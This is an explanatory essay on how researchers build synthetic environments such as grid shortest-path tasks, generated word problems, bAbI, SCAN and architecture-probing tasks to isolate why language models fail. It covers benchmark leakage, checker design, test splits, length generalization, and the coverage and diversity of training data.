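# Synthetic environments as a method for finding why AI models fail: how they are built, what they establish and what they cannot show

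## Why benchmark failures are hard to explain, and what a synthetic environment changes

To find out why AI models fail, researchers build synthetic environments, which are artificial tasks, produced by rules, in which the researcher decides what a model learns from, how it learns and how to draw answers from it. Models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, but a benchmark score can drop for many reasons at once. Synthetic environments, such as grid maps, block puzzles and arithmetic on random numbers, are deliberately small and unrealistic. This lets the researcher change one thing, leave the rest alone and see whether the failures go away.

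### A gap with several explanations

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty by comparing "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, with closely related models that answer more directly. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Both members of a pair got the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and were scored by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The two kinds of model scored about the same on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, a US exam for strong high-school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME.

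The problems may get harder from one set to the next, so that only the reasoning models can cope. Or the older problems may have leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a problem and its solution online can recall the answer without much reasoning, so leakage would raise the weaker model's score in each pair and hide the difference between the two on older problems. Under the first explanation, MATH-500 was too easy to require reasoning, while under the second, its scores are partly recall. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that people had done better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one while the models did worse, which suggests leakage. This evidence is weak, because problems that are hard for teenagers may not be hard for models, and each year's AIME has only 30 problems.

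There is more direct evidence of leakage for a different family of models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem's text. The model reproduced the missing 40% exactly for 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, 20% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8% of MATH-500 and none of the problems from either AIME exam. So Qwen does show leakage, and it decreases from MATH-500 to AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, the same order in which the gap between the model pairs widens. But Wu and colleagues did not test Claude or DeepSeek.

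A model can also fail because it runs out of tokens before it finishes reasoning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It scored 58.5% on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on the 30 problems from 2025. Leakage could produce such a gap, but the evidence suggests that the model ran out of tokens. It finished reasoning within 10,000 tokens on 62% of the older problems and only 36.7% of the new ones, and all 11 of the 2025 answers it finished were correct. The count of unfinished answers does not show why it ran out. The new problems may be harder or less familiar, or training on another model's outputs may have left it prone to loops.

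Altering the problems does not fully explain the failures either. *VAR-MATH* (2025) tests models on several variants of each competition problem and attributes the drop in scores to two "intertwined" factors, overfitting to the benchmark because of leakage and unstable reasoning across variants. The best models now score close to the maximum on the AIME itself, and the testing company Vals AI has archived its *AIME* leaderboard for that reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led it with 98.13% in April 2026. These scores do not explain why models failed in 2025, and the same ambiguity applies to any newer benchmark that models do fail.

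### Where a wrong answer can come from

A language model goes through several stages to produce an answer, and an error at any stage can make the answer wrong. In a hypothetical case, the correct answer to a counting problem is 204, but the model prints 214 because it counted some arrangements twice.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and it gets most of its general knowledge this way. If that text seldom showed how to correct for double counting, the model may not have learned the method. Some developers add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that continues next-token training on a narrower set of data. A gap in that data could have the same effect.

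Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on worked answers that the model learns to reproduce. Suppose every worked answer dealt with two overlapping groups, but the exam problem has three. The model has learned the method but still copies the two-group layout, so it answers 214.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones. The reward often depends only on the final number. A shortcut that happens to give the right number on the training problems therefore receives the same reward as sound reasoning, and on this problem the shortcut counts twice.

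Inference is the use of a trained model, and an inference strategy is a way of drawing answers from it, such as taking one best guess, voting among several samples, or searching. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer, 204, in 30% of its samples and 214 in 45%. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of ten is correct is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The model can therefore solve the problem, but a vote will usually discard the correct answer and return 214.

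The grader receives 214 in every case. For most large models, nobody outside the developer can trace that answer to its cause, because the training data are secret or too large to audit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) blames this for a long-running dispute over whether RL gives a model new abilities or sharpens old ones. Researchers cannot isolate what RL added without knowing which basic skills the model had already learned in pretraining. This is an example of a confound, a second factor that changes together with the one under study, so that their effects cannot be separated. From one AIME to the next, both the problems and the chance that a model has seen them change, and running the exam again does not separate the two effects.

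### What the environment changes

In a synthetic environment, a program called the generator produces problems and their correct answers. A second program, the checker, tests whether a model's answer, or each step of it, is correct. Because the problems come from rules, the researcher can make as many as the experiment needs, set their difficulty, and keep the test problems out of training. The researcher can then vary three factors: the training data, the training method and the inference strategy.

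"Cause" gets a narrow sense in this setting. A cause of a failure is a factor whose change, with everything else held fixed, changes how often the model fails. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, puts a formula to the idea. Boman splits inference into steps, from cutting the text into tokens to selecting each next token, and defines interventions on one step at a time. The quantity of interest is

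Δ = (error rate without the intervention) − (error rate with it),

averaged over many problems and, where sampling is random, over repeated runs. If Δ differs from zero, the system is sensitive to that intervention. Boman reports no experiments and stops at inference, but the same subtraction works for training: train two models that differ in one respect and compare their error rates.

A positive Δ shows that the intervention reduces errors but, as Boman warns, not that the step is the unique root cause. In the invented case, better worked answers might turn 214 into 204, and so might an inference strategy that checks each sample before choosing. Both would count as causes. The definition therefore gives a set of changes that help and a measure of how much each one helps, rather than a single cause of the failure.

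Two standards apply to any such result. It is internally valid if the experiment shows that the factor caused the effect within the environment. An experiment fails this standard if, for example, the model with more varied data also trained for longer, since either difference could have caused the effect. The result is externally valid if the same cause has the same effect elsewhere, such as on a real benchmark, and synthetic work has always been open to criticism on this second standard. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) make that criticism in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, which covers systems that people operate in ordinary language. They focus on ecological validity, the degree to which findings carry over to naturally occurring situations. Simple artificial grammars have a vocabulary of a few dozen words, richer ones produce questions that people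 struggle to read, and many artificial tasks are games that no one would play outside the laboratory. De Vries and colleagues would still use such tasks to try out new concepts, but not to pursue small improvements. That seems a sensible rule for explaining failures too. A large effect in a synthetic environment deserves a follow-up on real data, but an effect of a point or two is probably weak evidence about anything outside that environment.

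### Training inside the environment, or testing a finished model

The word "environment" can cover quite different experiments. *What's my model inside of?* (Tamari, 2023), a doctoral thesis, uses the word for the computational spaces in which researchers train, develop and evaluate models. For explaining a model's failures, it matters a great deal whether the model was trained in the environment or elsewhere.

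Zhang and colleagues generated 30 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems, divided them into separate portions for pretraining, mid-training and RL, and trained models of 100 million parameters on them from scratch. They know everything in the models' training data, so they can vary any factor. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same control to study timing. Its experiments keep one corpus of 796,175 puzzle examples fixed and vary when, and how often, the model trains on it. The drawback of this approach is that the models are small and their training data is limited. One response is to pair such experiments with more realistic ones, as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) does by using both the setting of Zhang and colleagues and models pretrained on real-world data.

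Shojaee and colleagues, by contrast, tested finished models. The AIME comparison had left them with two explanations and no way to choose between them, so they turned to four generated puzzles whose size they could set. They could vary the difficulty and the token budget, but Claude and DeepSeek had already been trained, and the researchers could not see how. When a model failed much earlier on one puzzle than on another, they could therefore only suggest that the web holds few examples of the first. Such tests have the advantage of examining models that people actually use, but they cannot confirm a guess about training data.

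Some studies control only part of a model's training. Wu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose pretraining data is unknown, and ran RL on it with randomly generated arithmetic problems. They wanted to explain why even random rewards improve Qwen's score on MATH-500. If the reason were Qwen's general strength in mathematics, random rewards should also help on fresh arithmetic, but they did not. Only correct rewards brought steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards, which favor wrong answers, quickly damaged the model's ability. The reward is clearly a cause of these differences, because Wu and colleagues varied only the reward. Their further conclusion, that leakage explains the MATH-500 gains, is well supported but less certain, because long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in more than freshness.

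Researchers also generate synthetic data to improve a model rather than to explain its failures, though the data can look the same. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes expanding the bAbI question-answering tasks with synthetic data to strengthen a model's abilities. A higher score is enough for that purpose, but explaining a failure requires a comparison in which only one thing changed. bAbI was originally created with an aim close to that.

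### Early history: bAbI and SCAN

Artificial tasks are much older than language models. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) traces them back to the XOR problem, a tiny logical function that helped to motivate neural networks. The paper's own bAbI tasks consist of 20 kinds of question about a simulated world in which characters walk between rooms and pick things up. Each task was meant to check one skill, as independently of the others as possible, just as a unit test in software checks one small piece of a program. Existing reading tests needed several skills for every question, so a failure gave little indication of which skill was missing. The bAbI design helped to explain at least one failure. The Memory Networks of the time, models with a separate store for earlier sentences, failed on simple yes/no questions, and Weston and colleagues traced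 this to how the models matched a question with stored facts. Adding a nonlinear matching function raised accuracy on that task from 52% to 100%. On path finding, the strongest Memory Network got 36%, and ten times as many training examples did not solve the task. Weston and colleagues insisted that the tasks were no substitute for real data.

SCAN followed two years later, with a narrower purpose. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* as a controlled setting for studying whether networks can recombine parts they already know. SCAN has 20,910 commands, such as "jump twice", each paired with its sequence of actions. After training on a random 80% of them, the best recurrent network (an older design than today's transformers) got 99.8% of the rest right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best result was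 20.8%. When the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations, the best network got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right.

Lake and Baroni then retrained that network with a few combined "jump" commands added, keeping "jump" at about a tenth of all training presentations. Adding eight combinations raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, sixteen to 77.8% and thirty-two to 88.4%. In Boman's terms, Δ is 87 percentage points for the last of these, so the lack of varied examples was a major cause of the failure. Controlling the data had shown what changed the score, but people still disagreed about what the score measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni later criticised their first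 tests themselves. The networks scored higher on a new set built from familiar words, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

### The running example: shortest paths

Path finding, the task that the Memory Networks had failed at, is also the task in a 2026 experiment that varies all three factors and serves as the running example from here on. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch to write out the shortest route between two points on a grid map, with no intermediate reasoning. They changed the training data, compared SFT with RL, and tried several inference strategies. They describe the data by its coverage, the share of a task's basic elements (here, locations on the map) that appear in the training questions, and its diversity, the number of different combinations in which each covered element appears.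 They measured spatial transfer, which is success on maps that the model never saw in shortest-path training, at path lengths that the training included, separately from length scaling, which is success on problems longer than any in training. The models found a shortest path more than 90% of the time on new maps, but did markedly worse when the paths were longer than those in training. Drawing more samples raised the success rate but didn't stop this decline, RL never beat the best SFT model, and adding a few slightly longer training paths helped considerably. An ordinary benchmark that mixed new maps with longer routes would have combined these results into a single disappointing score. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they chose control over realism, and that most of their results come from relatively small models in an artificial world.

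## Building the task, the checker and the test splits

Before training any models, Tong and colleagues had to decide what kind of problem to pose, how to write it down, how to grade the answers and which problems to hold back for testing. These decisions limit what a researcher can conclude from a model's failure, and other groups have made them differently.

### The class of problem

Tong and colleagues chose a class that they call sequential optimization problems. Such a problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule F that gives the next state for each state and action, a set of goal states, and an objective C that puts a cost on a whole sequence of actions. Starting from a state s₀, the solver looks for the actions a₁, …, aₙ that

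minimize C(s₀, a₁, …, aₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ) and sₙ is a goal state.

On a map, the states are locations, the actions are single steps north, south, east or west, the goal is the destination and the cost is the number of steps. A route can be bad even if every step in it is legal.

They also wanted the problem to be composable, which means that optimal solutions to parts of a problem join up into an optimal solution to the whole. If k is any state on an optimal route from i to j, then

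Opt(i, j) = Opt(i, k) ∘ Opt(k, j),

where ∘ means doing one and then the other. Shortest paths have this property. If there were a quicker way from i to k, swapping it in would shorten the whole route, so the original route could not have been the shortest. Plenty of problems lack the property. The longest route that never visits a place twice is one, because the longest first half and the longest second half may run through the same place.

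Composability makes a longer problem a fair test. A model that reliably finds 15-step routes can already, in a sense, solve both halves of a 30-step route, so its failure on the whole route needs explaining. However, the model must still find a suitable halfway point, which the formula treats as given.

There were also practical reasons for choosing shortest paths. A program can verify an answer exactly, and the researcher can set the length of the path, which is harder with other ways of getting around a map (a depth-first search, for instance, can take any number of steps). According to earlier theoretical work, language models can also learn the task, so it is more reasonable to look for the cause of a failure in the data or the training than to assume that no such model could learn it.

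### A three-by-three example

In a three-by-three grid of locations, each shortest route from the north-west corner to the south-east corner has two steps east (E) and two steps south (S), in any order, so there are 4!/(2!·2!) = 6 such routes. Blocking the edge that leads east out of the starting corner removes the three routes that begin with E, leaving SSEE, SESE and SEES.

All three are correct, so the checker must accept a set of answers. If it stored only SSEE, a perfect model that chose evenly among the three would be marked wrong two times out of three, and the researcher would look for the cause of failures that never happened. The problem gets much worse on larger grids, since a trip of ten steps east and ten south on an open grid has 184,756 shortest routes. The checker of Tong and colleagues counts an answer as correct if it belongs to the set of shortest paths, and the success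 rate is the share of test questions answered correctly. A program can check an answer without listing the whole set by following the moves, making sure that none crosses a blocked edge, and comparing the number of steps with the shortest distance.

The small grid also shows why the halfway point matters. With the edge blocked, the only shortest route to the center is SE, and from there both ES and SE lead to the far corner. Joining the halves gives SEES and SESE, both shortest routes. The north-east corner now takes four steps to reach and the far corner two more, so a route through it has six steps instead of four, even though each half is as short as possible.

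That six-step detour is still a valid path because it reaches the destination without crossing a blocked edge. Tong and colleagues calculate a valid-path rate as well as the success rate, which helps distinguish a model that fails to reach the destination from one that gets there by a poor route.

### Teaching the map without teaching the route

In the training data, a question gives the names of the start and the destination, followed by a colon. The answer repeats the start, lists the moves as letters and ends with the destination. If the corners of the small grid were called 17 and 42, one training example would read "17 42 : 17 S E S E 42", with a marker at each end. During supervised fine-tuning, only the part after the colon counts toward the training loss, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. At test time, it receives the question and has to write the answer.

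Tong and colleagues used the directions E, W, N and S for the answer rather than the names of the locations along the way. With names, a model could memorize which ones tend to follow one another and join familiar strings together. The four letters are the same on every map, and a model can't use them correctly without keeping track of where it is.

The question does not describe the map, so the model must already have learned which locations are connected. It learns this in pretraining, from 10 million random walks (about 1.3 billion tokens) over all the maps, including those reserved for testing. The test maps are therefore not entirely new to the model, but it has not been trained on efficient routes through them. Tong and colleagues chose 10 million walks after trying 2, 5 and 8 million. The share of valid paths rose with the amount of data and leveled off at 10 million.

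This design would fail if the walks themselves taught the model to find shortest paths. To prevent this, Tong and colleagues made every walk much longer than any path in the later training, and then tested the pretrained model on shortest-path questions. Its valid-path rate was 1.0 and its shortest-path rate was 0.00. On average, the shortest path was about 7% as long as the model's path. After fine-tuning on shortest paths, the shortest-path rate was 0.97.

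So the pretrained model did not already have the skill. The test is weaker evidence about whether it had partial knowledge, because a model that has seen only long walks will probably write long walks, whatever it has learned about distances. Partial knowledge would matter mainly for claims about where the skill came from, and would not invalidate a comparison between two fine-tuned models with the same pretraining. Because the long walks are much longer than the test paths, it is also harder to blame a failure on text positions the model had never seen.

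The model has 8 layers, with 8 attention heads in each, and follows the design of Meta's Llama models. Making it answer without written reasoning removes a source of variation, because it can't fail by running out of tokens while reasoning or by writing a muddled plan. But the results may not apply to models that can write out a plan first. Tong and colleagues point out that writing a path move by move is itself a bit like reasoning step by step. That comparison is fair, although the model can't take back a bad move once it has written it.

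### New maps and longer paths

The training map is a 50-by-40 grid of 2,000 locations, with many of its edges blocked. Training questions use 80% of the locations, and the other 20% are for testing longer paths. Three separate test maps, of 30 by 30, 40 by 40 and 50 by 50, share no locations with the training map and differ from it in how many edges are blocked.

Using separate maps for training and testing makes it less likely that a model succeeds only because the test items resemble the training items. Holding back some pairs of locations on the training map would have been simpler, but Tong and colleagues argue that holding out items within one domain can make a model look better than it is, at least in language. "Run" and "walk" have similar internal representations, so a model trained on one may handle the other because of that similarity, without having learned a general rule. The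 same concern applies to SCAN, where the held-out word "jump" was a verb of motion, like other verbs in the training data.

Training paths are at most 20 steps long. The length test groups paths by length, including 21 to 30 and 31 to 40 steps, with 3,000 pairs of locations in each group. Tong and colleagues run it on both the training map and the new maps, so they can see how a model does when only the map is new, when only the length is new, and when both are.

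If training sets that covered more of the map also contained longer paths, either difference could explain an improvement. To rule this out, Tong and colleagues compared path lengths in training sets that covered between 1% and 80% of the map. The average stayed at about 13.25 steps, with a standard deviation of about 4.85, so greater coverage did not bring longer paths.

### Word problems built from graphs

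To get problems closer to school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues adapted GSM-Infinite, an existing generator of word problems. Each problem starts as a dependency graph. The nodes are quantities, such as the number of lions in a zoo, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second quantity is calculated from the first by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Because the arrows never form a loop, the generator can pick numbers for the quantities that depend on no others, calculate the rest in order, and make one of the results the answer to the problem.

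Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, which they define as the number of arrows in the graph. Story templates can turn the same graph into a problem about animals in zoos, teachers and schools, or a film festival, so the researcher can vary the story and the mathematics independently.

One of their examples is about schools in three invented cities. Westhaven has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, which makes 8 schools in total. Brightford has as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools, so 8, and Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Brightford, so 16. Evervale's elementary schools equal its high schools plus Westhaven's 2 medical schools. If Evervale has 22 schools altogether, how many of them are high schools? Calling the number x gives

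x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2.

The problem doesn't state that a city's total is the sum of its three kinds of school. The generator can leave out some dependencies, which tests whether a model fills them in. The problem also mentions Brightford's elementary and high schools, which the solution doesn't need. The equation at the end appears because the generator was working in reverse, hiding a quantity and providing a total that depends on it. In its forward mode, it asks for the last quantity in the chain.

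The 100-million-parameter models have 12 layers and follow the design of Qwen2.5. Zhang and colleagues derived their vocabulary of 2,200 tokens from the synthetic text. In the main experiment, the models are pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Half of this data has 8 to 10 operations, and the three stories appear in equal parts. The test problems fall into bands of 2 to 10, 11 to 14 and 15 to 20 operations. These boundaries reflect what the pretrained model can solve with 128 attempts per problem, which is nearly everything in the lowest band, some of the middle band and almost nothing in the highest. A larger model would presumably need different bands.

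To test breadth, Zhang and colleagues make one story setting rare. In some experiments, problems set in schools make up at most 1% of pretraining and have only two operations, while problems set in zoos have up to 20. This tests whether a model can apply what it learned from the zoo problems to the school problems.

To keep test problems out of training, the researchers convert each problem and its solution to a standard text form, compute a hash and discard any duplicates. This catches only exact copies, so a test problem that repeats a training graph with different numbers would get through. Good results within the trained range could therefore partly reflect familiar structures. The test of depth is safer, because a graph with 15 operations cannot have appeared in a training set limited to 10.

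A word problem also differs from a map question in that it contains its own facts, apart from the unstated sums, while a map question requires the model to recall every connection from pretraining. A wrong route could therefore come from a forgotten edge rather than from bad planning. The perfect valid-path rate after pretraining makes this unlikely as a general explanation, because a model that had forgotten many edges would sometimes try to cross a blocked one.

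### Grading every step

A model that has misread half of the schools problem can still easily guess the answer, 2, so Zhang and colleagues also grade the working.

Their models learn to write solutions as a series of definitions, in which each line names a quantity, gives it a letter and calculates its value. A parser cuts the solution into these lines, notes which earlier quantities each line uses and evaluates the arithmetic. The result is a graph of the model's own solution, which the checker compares with the correct one. For each quantity v in the correct graph, the score s(v) is 1 if the model defined v, calculated it from the right quantities and got the right value. Otherwise s(v) is 0. The process accuracy is the average,

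process accuracy = (1/|V|) · Σ s(v),

where |V| is the number of quantities in the correct graph. A solution passes only if the process accuracy is exactly 1 and the final answer is right. If a graph had nine quantities and the model got eight of them right, its process accuracy would be 8/9 and it would fail. Zhang and colleagues apply this standard to all their pass@k figures, so a lucky guess among 128 attempts doesn't count.

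Because the checker is this strict, it measures whether the model followed the intended derivation, which is a little narrower than whether its reasoning was sound. It allows extra lines but fails any solution that leaves out a required one, even if the model did that step correctly without writing it down. It also fails a solution if a line has the right value but the wrong source. In the schools problem, a model might correctly write that Westhaven has 3 elementary schools without referring to the high schools, and the whole solution would fail because that dependency is missing.

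The shortest-path checker is more lenient, because it accepts any shortest route and ignores how the model found it. The step-level checker is clearly better for explaining failures, because it shows where a solution first went wrong. It works because the models have learned only one way of writing solutions. It would be much harder to apply to a commercial chatbot, which might set out the same argument in many different ways.

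### Five tasks for comparing architectures

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, designed synthetic tasks for a different purpose, to compare architectures, the internal designs of models. On ordinary benchmarks, noise tends to hide the differences between architectures. When Allen-Zhu trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, changing only the random seed, which controls random choices in training such as the starting weights and the order of the data, moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on one benchmark and 9 on another. Two architectures may differ by only 2 points. On synthetic tasks, one architecture can score 90% and another 5%.

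There are five tasks, each meant to isolate one skill:

- Depo tests the depth of reasoning. The model reads the links of a closed loop in shuffled order and has to name the item k steps after a given one. In the loop A→C→D→B→A, the item two steps after A is D. The real loops have up to 375 items, and k goes up to 8, or to 16 in a version with smaller loops.
- Brevo tests breadth. The model reads a dependency graph of up to 110 items and lists everything that a given item depends on, directly or indirectly, with each item placed after the ones it needs.
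- Capo measures how much knowledge a model can store. It reads invented biographies of between 50,000 and 2 million people, sees each person 100 times in varied wording, and gets a score in bits per parameter.
- Mano tests whether a model can calculate with facts it has memorized. It works out expressions of up to 16 operations and gives only the remainder after division by 23. For (5 × 7) + (3 − 10) = 28, the answer is 5.
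- Lano tests a grasp of grammar. The model learns from sentences that follow an invented set of rules, hundreds of symbols long, and then has to produce valid sentences of its own.

Brevo has the same issue as the small grid, since a graph usually has several valid orderings. Its checker accepts any valid ordering but gives no partial credit. For Lano, a parser has to process the whole sentence to decide whether the rules could have produced it, because a few symbols on their own are ambiguous.

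Allen-Zhu selected the tasks by four criteria. They should not be shallow, which rules out copying text, since even a tiny model can do that. They should test reasoning that the model does without writing it down. A model that can do 4 steps internally can cover 32 by writing 8 lines, but only the 4 internal steps reflect its architecture. The tasks should not emphasize length generalization (also called length scaling). They should also involve skills that are useful in practice and that a model couldn't hand over to a tool, which excludes adding ten-digit numbers.

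The other two environments, from Tong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, break some of these rules. Zhang and colleagues let their models write out every step. Ordinary software can find the shortest path on a map perfectly, so that task probably breaks the last rule. This is a weak objection to either study, because both keep the architecture fixed and vary the training, whereas Allen-Zhu varies the architecture and needs tasks that reveal its effects.

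Allen-Zhu gives all the architectures the same limited amount of training, so when one fails a task, Allen-Zhu concludes that it learns the skill more slowly, not that it could never learn it. The same caution applies to a small model that fails on long paths after a fixed number of training steps.

### Whether to test length at all

The sources disagree most sharply about using length as a test. Allen-Zhu advises against relying on it because the results depend on the random seed and the order of the training data. Allen-Zhu also argues that models tuned for very long inputs can get worse at inputs of ordinary length, and that in practice systems usually condense a long input before reasoning about it. Yet length is one of the two main tests in the shortest-path study, and the problems with 15 to 20 operations used by Zhang and colleagues also test length in a way.

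Length generalization can vary widely between training runs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), which Allen-Zhu cites, reports near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit addition, but with large differences across ten runs with different seeds. The paper attributes the differences to the starting weights and the order of the data. Different starting weights alone can be enough to cause such variation. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models were trained on one form of addition at lengths of up to 16 and related tasks at lengths of up to 32, with the same data in all five runs. Accuracy on the addition task rose quickly and stayed high up to length 16. At lengths 17 to 32 it fluctuated during training, and some runs never learned to solve the longer problems.

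In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. Every model learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly, but some used just one of their two attention layers, the parts that let a model draw on other tokens. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, a model's accuracy either stayed perfect or fell to around zero. Only the models that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

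Gatmiry and colleagues trace part of the difference to numbers that lie close together. The one-layer method cannot sort even a short run of consecutive integers. Such tight spacing is rare among 16 random numbers, so it hardly affects the training score, but it becomes common as the list grows. But when the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the models that relied on one attention layer did better on long inputs.

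This supports Allen-Zhu's advice when the aim is to rank architectures. With one run per design, the winner may just be the one whose starting weights happened to lead to the better algorithm. But the sorting experiment also gives a good reason to test models on longer lists. The two kinds of model were indistinguishable on lists of 16 numbers, and only longer lists revealed a difference that the training score did not show.

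In the shortest-path study, the decline on longer paths is probably too large and regular to be explained by this kind of noise. Tong and colleagues found it with every amount of training data they tried, on both familiar and new maps, and chance variation in starting weights would be unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. Smaller differences are less reliable, so if one training method beat another by a few points on 40-step paths, researchers would need several runs of each, with different seeds, to show that the method was responsible.

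## Varying the training data while holding the rest fixed

Adding training data usually changes several things at once. Suppose a researcher doubles the number of routes in the shortest-path training set and the model gets better on new maps. The extra routes may cover more of the map, connect familiar locations in new ways, or be longer than the old ones. The model has probably also trained for longer. Any of these could explain the improvement.

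To rule out the amount of data as an explanation, researchers usually change the mix of examples but keep their total number fixed. Adding examples of one kind then means removing examples of another, so the researcher has to choose which kind to reduce, and that choice affects what the result means.

### More questions or more answers

Most trips on a grid have several shortest routes, so there are two ways to spend a fixed number of training examples. One is to give a single answer to each of many questions, and the other is to give many answers to each of fewer questions. Tong and colleagues fixed a budget B and required that

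number of questions × answers per question = B.

The experiments covered five budgets, from 5% to 80% of the possible training records, and tested the models on the three unseen maps at path lengths within the training range. At a low budget, models trained on distinct questions with one answer each had a success rate of 94%, compared with 82% for models trained on fewer questions with 32 answers each. Distinct questions also gave higher success rates at the other budgets, but adding more of them soon stopped helping. At the largest budgets, hundreds of thousands of extra questions made almost no difference.

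With 32 examples per question, the budget covers only about a thirty-second as many questions, and this reduction may account for the whole 12-point gap. The gap therefore does not show that extra answers do harm. To isolate the effect of extra answers, a researcher would train one model with one answer per question and another with 32, using the same few questions for both and letting the total number of examples grow. Tong and colleagues claim only that one good answer per question seems to be enough under SFT.

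The two training sets may also have differed in the lengths and directions of their trips, because many questions have fewer than 32 answers. On an open grid, a trip straight east has one shortest route, a trip of three steps east and three south has 20, and a trip of four and four has 70. When a question had too few routes, Tong and colleagues used all of them and made up the total with examples from other questions. The set with many answers per question therefore probably contained a larger share of long, diagonal trips. How much of the gap this explains is unclear, but comparing the path lengths in the two sets would help to settle it.

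In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found no advantage in using more distinct questions when training on real mathematics problems. They fine-tuned four existing language models on worked solutions, sampling about 64,000 solutions each time and keeping the correct ones. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was virtually the same whether they used 500 problems with 128 samples each or 16,000 problems with 4 samples each. This 32-fold difference in the number of problems is about as large as the one in the map experiment.

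The most likely reason is that the training served a different purpose. The map model could not find shortest paths at all before fine-tuning, so the examples had to teach it the rule. Yu and colleagues used models that already knew a good deal of mathematics, and they argue that the worked solutions mainly taught these models a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going. Solutions with wrong final answers taught this nearly as well, since models trained only on them reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct solutions. If they are right, 500 problems may be plenty for this purpose.

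However, Yu and colleagues did not test one solution per problem, the allocation that worked best on the maps. Tong and colleagues also repeated their comparison on mathematical word problems, and using more questions again gave better results, so the difference between maps and mathematics does not fully explain the disagreement.

### Coverage and diversity

If distinct questions are worth more than extra answers, the next choice is which questions to include. Tong and colleagues separate two properties. Let V be the set of locations on the training map, V_train the locations that appear in the training questions, and P the set of pairs of a start and a destination in those questions. Then

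coverage c = |V_train| / |V|

diversity d = |P| / |V_train|

where the bars stand for the number of items in a set. Coverage lies between 0 and 1. Diversity is the average number of different destinations for each start, and it can run from 1 to |V| − 1. The training map has 2,000 locations, so 4% coverage means 80 locations, and 8 destinations for each of them make 640 questions.

Tong and colleagues measure diversity as d, the number of destinations per start. They don't divide d by the |V_train| − 1 possible destinations because |V_train| equals c|V|, so the resulting fraction would depend on coverage. In the example, the fraction would be 8/79, or about 10%. If coverage then rose to 32%, or 640 locations, keeping the fraction at 10% would take about 65 destinations per start. A researcher who meant to change only coverage would also have multiplied the number of destinations per start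 by eight. With the undivided definition, each start keeps its 8 destinations as coverage rises.

The drawback is that d does not measure what share of the possible combinations a training set contains. Having 64 destinations per start covers 81% of the possible destinations when there are 80 locations, but only 10% when there are 640.

Coverage also refers only to the training map, so a model with high coverage has had no more practice on the test maps than one with low coverage. If it does better on the test maps, it must have learned a more general way of finding routes.

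Tong and colleagues varied coverage from 4% to 80% and doubled diversity step by step from 1 to 128. Four of the success rates on the unseen maps show how the two properties interact:

| | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 4% coverage | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 32% coverage | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With 80 locations, each start has at most 79 possible destinations, so the top setting of 128 is impossible and the high-diversity entries may not represent the same number of destinations. More diversity still added 21 percentage points at low coverage and 44 at the higher coverage.

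### Why the blame does not always divide

The order in which a developer fixes poor coverage and poor diversity changes how much of the failure each appears to explain. The worst of these four models succeeds 8% of the time, and fixing both problems adds 83 points. Fixing coverage first adds 39 points, and fixing diversity then adds 44. In the other order, fixing diversity adds 21 points and fixing coverage adds 62.

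Both factors are causes of the failure, but the size of each effect depends on the level of the other factor, and 23 of the 83 points appear only when both improve. Dividing those 23 points between the factors requires a convention, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one over another. An even split, for example, would give coverage 50.5 points and diversity 32.5. Boman's Δ, the difference in error rate with and without a change, is still well defined once the conditions are stated. They matter because Δ for diversity is 21 points in one row of the table and 44 in the other.

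Whether diversity matters more at high coverage depends on the measure. As coverage rises from 4% to 32%, the gain in success from diversity roughly doubles in percentage points but falls from 3.6-fold to 1.9-fold as a ratio.

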